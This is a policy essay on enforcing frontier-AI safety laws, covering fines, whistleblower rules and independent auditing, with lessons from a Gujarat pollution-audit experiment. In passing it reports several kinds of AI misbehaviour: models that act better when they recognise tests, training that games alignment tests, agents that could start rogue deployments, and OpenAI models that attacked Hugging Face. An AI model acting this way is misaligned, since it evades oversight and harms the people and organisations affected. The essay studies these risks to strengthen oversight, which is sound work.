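LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the act. For dangers that break no law, it protects only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming might not qualify. Contractors, who do a good deal of the ethics work at technology companies, are not employees, so neither protection covers them.

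The law also protects employees only when they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate the problem. Outside evaluators such as METR are not included. So even if the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed counted as covered employees, SB 53 would probably not protect what they told METR.

It could help an employee who had gone to the Attorney General instead. The employee would need to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule is useful in disputes where both sides may be partly right.

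New York's general labour law protects employees who report some public dangers, which partly makes up for the lack of such protection in RAISE. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and volunteers, and it has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### What a million-dollar fine can deter

RAISE's full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a company's annual revenue. If the chance of detection is 25 percent, the expected fine is $250,000, which the smallest of these companies takes in about every four and a half hours.

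Suppose a company could make an extra $10 million in profit by skipping a test its framework requires and releasing a model a month early. By the penalty formula for two competing companies, the fine would have to exceed $10 million ÷ 0.25, or $40 million. The maximum fine under RAISE is $1 million, so even if detection were certain, the company would be $9 million better off after paying.

The Attorney General might count several violations in one release, such as skipping the test, claiming to have run it, and leaving it out of the required report. If a court treated the last two as subsequent violations, the penalties would total $7 million, with an expected cost of $1.75 million. Under the original limits of $10 million and $30 million, they would have totaled $70 million, with an expected cost of $17.5 million, which is more than the company stood to gain.

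The European penalty is much larger. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a 3 percent fine is $300 million, or an expected $75 million if the chance of detection is 25 percent. That would deter the $10 million violation, but not one worth $1 billion. At the same chance of detection, a 3 percent fine would deter the larger violation only if the company's revenue were above about $133 billion.

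A company caught in a breach risks more than a fine. A lawsuit can expose internal emails, worry insurers and give investors grounds to sue. Some breaches are almost certain to be discovered, because anyone can notice a missing safety report. A $1 million fine is reason enough to produce a report on time if doing so costs less than $1 million. The state fines are therefore better suited to making companies publish documents than to making them delay a profitable model.

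### Why a company might promise less

Three American states now enforce, or will soon enforce, frameworks that companies write themselves. A company might write in its framework, "We will complete all our biological tests before every release," or it might write, "We will run the tests we consider appropriate." Either sentence could satisfy a law that requires the company to describe its approach. But an attorney general could easily prove a breach of the first and would struggle to prove a breach of the second, so a careful lawyer will recommend the second.

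Before these laws, a company that broke the stricter promise harmed only its reputation. Now it also risks a fine and an investigation, while the vaguer promise is nearly as safe as before. A lawyer would now remove a commitment like xAI's numerical limit on how often its models could lie. Anthropic's separate document for SB 53 attaches no binding safeguards to its levels of risk, as one would expect if companies respond by making vaguer promises, although Anthropic may have had other reasons.

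Larger fines alone would make the problem worse, because companies would risk more money by making precise promises. Companies can also loosen a promise that has become inconvenient. SB 53 gives them up to 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification for it, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only after it has taken effect.

Some pressures discourage weak frameworks. All three states prohibit misleading claims about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, so it is legally risky to boast about strict safeguards in a blog post and file a weak framework. Business customers may also compare the frameworks. But neither pressure stops all the companies from adopting the same vague wording.

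A legal minimum would reduce what a company gains by promising as little as possible, while still allowing it to promise more. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE amendment, introduced two bills in the New York State Senate on the same day in May 2026. One would set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks, and the other would add outside verification.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI also wanted SB 53 to go further, although the company had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert told the magazine that stricter rules might prevent a catastrophe but could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Both could be true, and the effect on competitors isn't necessarily an objection, because a company that will accept a limit only if its rivals do should want a law that covers them.

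### The case for flexible standards

Legislators may set the wrong standard. If a statute in 2023 had required the quick tests of biological knowledge that Anthropic's models soon outgrew, companies might still be running those tests and meeting the legal standard. When nobody knows which safeguards work best, there is a good argument for letting companies try different ones and report the results.

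*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite, offers a way to keep that flexibility. In what they call "enforced self-regulation", each company writes rules suited to its own business, a regulator approves them or sends them back, and breaking an approved rule is an offence. California has companies write their own rules and penalises breaches, but it doesn't require a regulator's approval. With an approval step, the state could reject a framework that committed a company to nothing, and it still wouldn't have to design the tests itself. The regulator would need staff who understood frontier models well enough to recognise an empty commitment, and companies can usually pay such people more.

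Ayres and Braithwaite also thought regulators should have a rising scale of sanctions. A regulator starts with advice and persuasion, since many companies will correct a problem once told about it. If that fails, the regulator moves to warnings, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. Persuasion works better when the company knows what will follow if it refuses. A regulator with strong powers in reserve seldom has to mention them, which fits Short and Toffel's finding that industrial facilities kept their commitments better when regulators watched them closely than when regulators explicitly threatened them.

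The American state laws cover only the lower part of this scale. An attorney general can send a warning letter and later sue for $1 million, but none of the three acts lets a regulator suspend a model because it is dangerous. EU law covers more of the scale, since the Commission can start by requesting information and go as far as ordering a recall.

A regulator can sensibly start gently with a late report or a badly written framework. Doing so would be reckless with a model that seemed able to help someone make a biological weapon, because the first mistake could be irreversible. In such cases, the regulator needs the power to begin with an order to stop.

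### Bills in Congress

No federal law gives an American regulator that power over frontier models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

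- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add those federal powers but would not set binding safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

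The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further by outlawing superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development.

Requiring approval before release, as Schiff proposes, would prevent a company from releasing a model first and hoping that nobody noticed a skipped test. But approval would come too late to prevent accidents during development. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of preventing the attack than officials who first saw the model when OpenAI was ready to release it.

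## Outside inspection and who pays for it

Evaluators based inside an AI company could still miss a breach, or notice one and not report it. To detect a breach, an inspector needs the company to have made a promise specific enough that breaking it would be clear, such as a promise to finish a named set of tests before each release. The inspector also needs the test logs, a chance to question the staff who ran the tests, and access to the model itself, including versions that only employees use.

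Inspectors need skill as well as access. An inspector who didn't know how to get a model to perform at its best would probably have missed the flaw in some of Anthropic's early tests. Inspectors must also be free to publish any problems they find, or at least to tell someone who can impose a penalty. Their income should not depend on the verdict, and this condition has the best experimental evidence.

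### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. The scheme had many of the safeguards reformers usually ask for. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid an average of about $480 for an audit that typically cost around $800 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

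*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement on 473 plants. A random 240 carried on as before. The other 233 had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random, who received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors whose figures came closest to the repeat measurements earned more.

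Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

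Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. That estimate is fairly uncertain, and capping the few most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its power if it exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for a small excess.

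The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, since every plant in the new arrangement got all the parts. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

### What carries over to AI

Auditors in Gujarat understated pollution even though it had an agreed measure and a second inspection could expose them. AI auditors have more room to be lenient because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. The risk that auditors will favor the companies that pay them is therefore probably greater in AI.

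The remedy is harder to copy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could prove false, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A company can report good results on alignment tests, but its training may simply have taught the model to do well on them.

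AI tests would be easier to repeat than factory emissions measurements in one way, because a company can save an exact copy of a model and a second team can run the same tests on it, while a factory's past emissions can't be measured again. Different results would show that at least one team had made a mistake, but two teams that agree may still both be wrong, because some models recognise tests and behave better during them. Factories could also perform better during inspections, since auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. But a factory manager would have known this was happening, while an AI company may not know that its model behaves differently when tested.

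Random assignment would also need changes. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and a visit took about a day. AI has only a handful of frontier developers and few people able to inspect them, and an evaluator may need months to learn how a company trains its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to get to know a client. An AI evaluator might stay for two or three years, while a different team repeats some of the work.

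An honest inspector also needs a regulator who will act on the findings. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat knew that their regulator would. If a company could gain $10 million by skipping a test, raising the chance of detection from 25 to 80 percent lowers the fine needed to deter the company from $40 million to $12.5 million. Even the lower fine is far more than New York's maximum for a first violation.

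### Who chooses and pays AI inspectors

The companies that signed the White House accord are to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. If companies pick and pay these auditors themselves, they will recreate the old system in Gujarat. It helps if the auditor is a large firm with many clients, because it has more reputation to lose than a small one. Duflo and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because without oversight, reporting in the United States has been unreliable even where a few firms dominate the audit market.

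Anthropic has stricter rules for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. Under the April 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company selects the reviewers in consultation with its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. In a full review, the reviewers see a nearly unredacted report, comment on whether Anthropic's cuts to the public version were reasonable, and may publish anything that isn't confidential. But a full review is compulsory only in some cases, and Anthropic decides whether a case qualifies.

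Voluntary reviews can have weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review of its August report or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Anthropic had already let METR publish criticism in May, when METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR published that review together with a second one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

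The embedded evaluators that Amodei announced in September 2026 go further. Their job is to check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished products. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR in October as the first organisation to get this employee-like access. Anthropic provides equipment and office space for six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. No law requires these arrangements, so Anthropic can presumably end them.

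The first results of this access came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) publicly disagrees with Anthropic about the threshold for automated research, although it agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR no longer needed approval to publish, but Anthropic could still redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

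| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can dismiss | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | Researchers, by random draw | A central fund | Not the plant | Nothing necessarily; reports go to the regulator |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | The company | Presumably the company | No agreed date for any findings |
| Full reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic, after consulting its board and trust | The policy leaves this open | Anthropic can choose someone else next time | The reviewer's report, without confidential details |
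| METR's team inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with equipment and office space from Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic | METR's conclusions, after Anthropic's redactions |

METR is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free, and it turns down donations from frontier companies' employees. This funding arrangement removes the incentive that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat, but METR still can't do its work unless companies give it access.

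Early in 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies shared their most capable internal models, and none could veto the final publication. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* admits, with unusual frankness, that the need for good working relationships with the companies affected METR's decisions. The evaluators set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and they sometimes left out an unflattering claim that they considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. They still published the unwelcome finding that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. A less scrupulous evaluator would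 have the same reason to please the companies and might not disclose its effect.

### Objections to letting inspectors in

An evaluator who knows a company's secrets is a target for anyone who wants to steal them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

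Companies can reduce this risk by having inspectors work on company equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, so that fewer secrets leave the company. Deciding what to publish is harder. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That aim is sensible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the race worse. But a company could give the same reason for redacting a passage that was merely embarrassing. A public official with the right to read the full report could settle disputes over redactions without revealing the redacted text.

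Good evaluators are scarce, and AI companies can usually pay them more than outside inspectors can. Nuclear plants solved this by lending each other inspectors, but AI companies could hardly do that without showing their plans to competitors. However, there are few companies to inspect, and much of the work doesn't need a leading researcher. An ordinary auditor can check whether a test finished before a release date, so the experts could concentrate on whether the tests were any good. Anthropic already plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures, though not of whether its models are safe. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

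Inspectors can also adopt the company's point of view, especially if they share its offices and hope to work there. Anthropic's minimum rules on conflicts of interest cover shares and close personal relationships, but not future jobs. A ban on joining the company for a year or two after an inspection would help, but it would make inspectors harder to recruit. The results from Gujarat are encouraging because the same audit firms became more truthful once a plant could no longer sack them and somebody checked their work. A legal right of entry would give AI evaluators similar protection.

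Approval could also make people less careful than they would have been without any inspection. In Gujarat the false reports probably fooled few of the people involved, since the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The public might be more trusting of an AI company with a well-known auditor. Evaluators can guard against misplaced trust by stating exactly what they examined. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and explain that they relied only on Anthropic's own report. Companies tend to leave out such warnings when they quote the verdict in an announcement, so a regulator could require them to include the warnings. Cotra would rather see more of the evidence made public, so that other researchers can work out what a safety standard should require.

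### Accreditation, pooled funding and government evaluators

Accounting offers a model for accreditation. In 2002, after Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit American public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. A similar board for AI could keep out auditors who don't understand frontier models. But Gujarat's auditors were already certified, and American companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Accreditation would do more if the board also had other teams repeat a sample of each auditor's work and withdrew its approval from auditors who kept missing problems.

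Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious version in 2019. Governments would set the results they wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Competition among the regulators might produce better methods than a ministry would, but it might also reward the most lenient regulator unless the government checked results closely and revoked licences.

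Pooled funding deals with that problem more directly. Every frontier developer would pay a levy into a common fund, and an independent body would assign the evaluators and pay them from it. New York already makes large developers pay for the state office that will oversee them. The sums need not be large. If each evaluator cost $1 million a year, including overheads, a team of 20 would cost $20 million, or 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of a company that took in $10 billion. The independent body would also need protection from the companies, because an industry association in charge of the fund could pick the most lenient evaluators.

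Government evaluators would have the strongest position if the law gave them a right of entry. The company could not dismiss them, and they could read material too sensitive to publish and report a breach directly to someone with the power to punish it. The European Commission can already run its own evaluations, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put federal evaluators inside American companies. However, a government that sees AI as a race against another country may not welcome an inspector's reasons for slowing down. The government could hire independent evaluators for most of the work and have its own staff repeat part of it, which would make it harder for either group to hide a bad result.

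Anthropic wrote in its April policy that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. Amodei has also asked governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators. A law that only copied Anthropic's arrangement would let each company choose its own evaluator. To get the benefit of the Gujarat reform, legislators would have to take that choice away from every company, including Anthropic.
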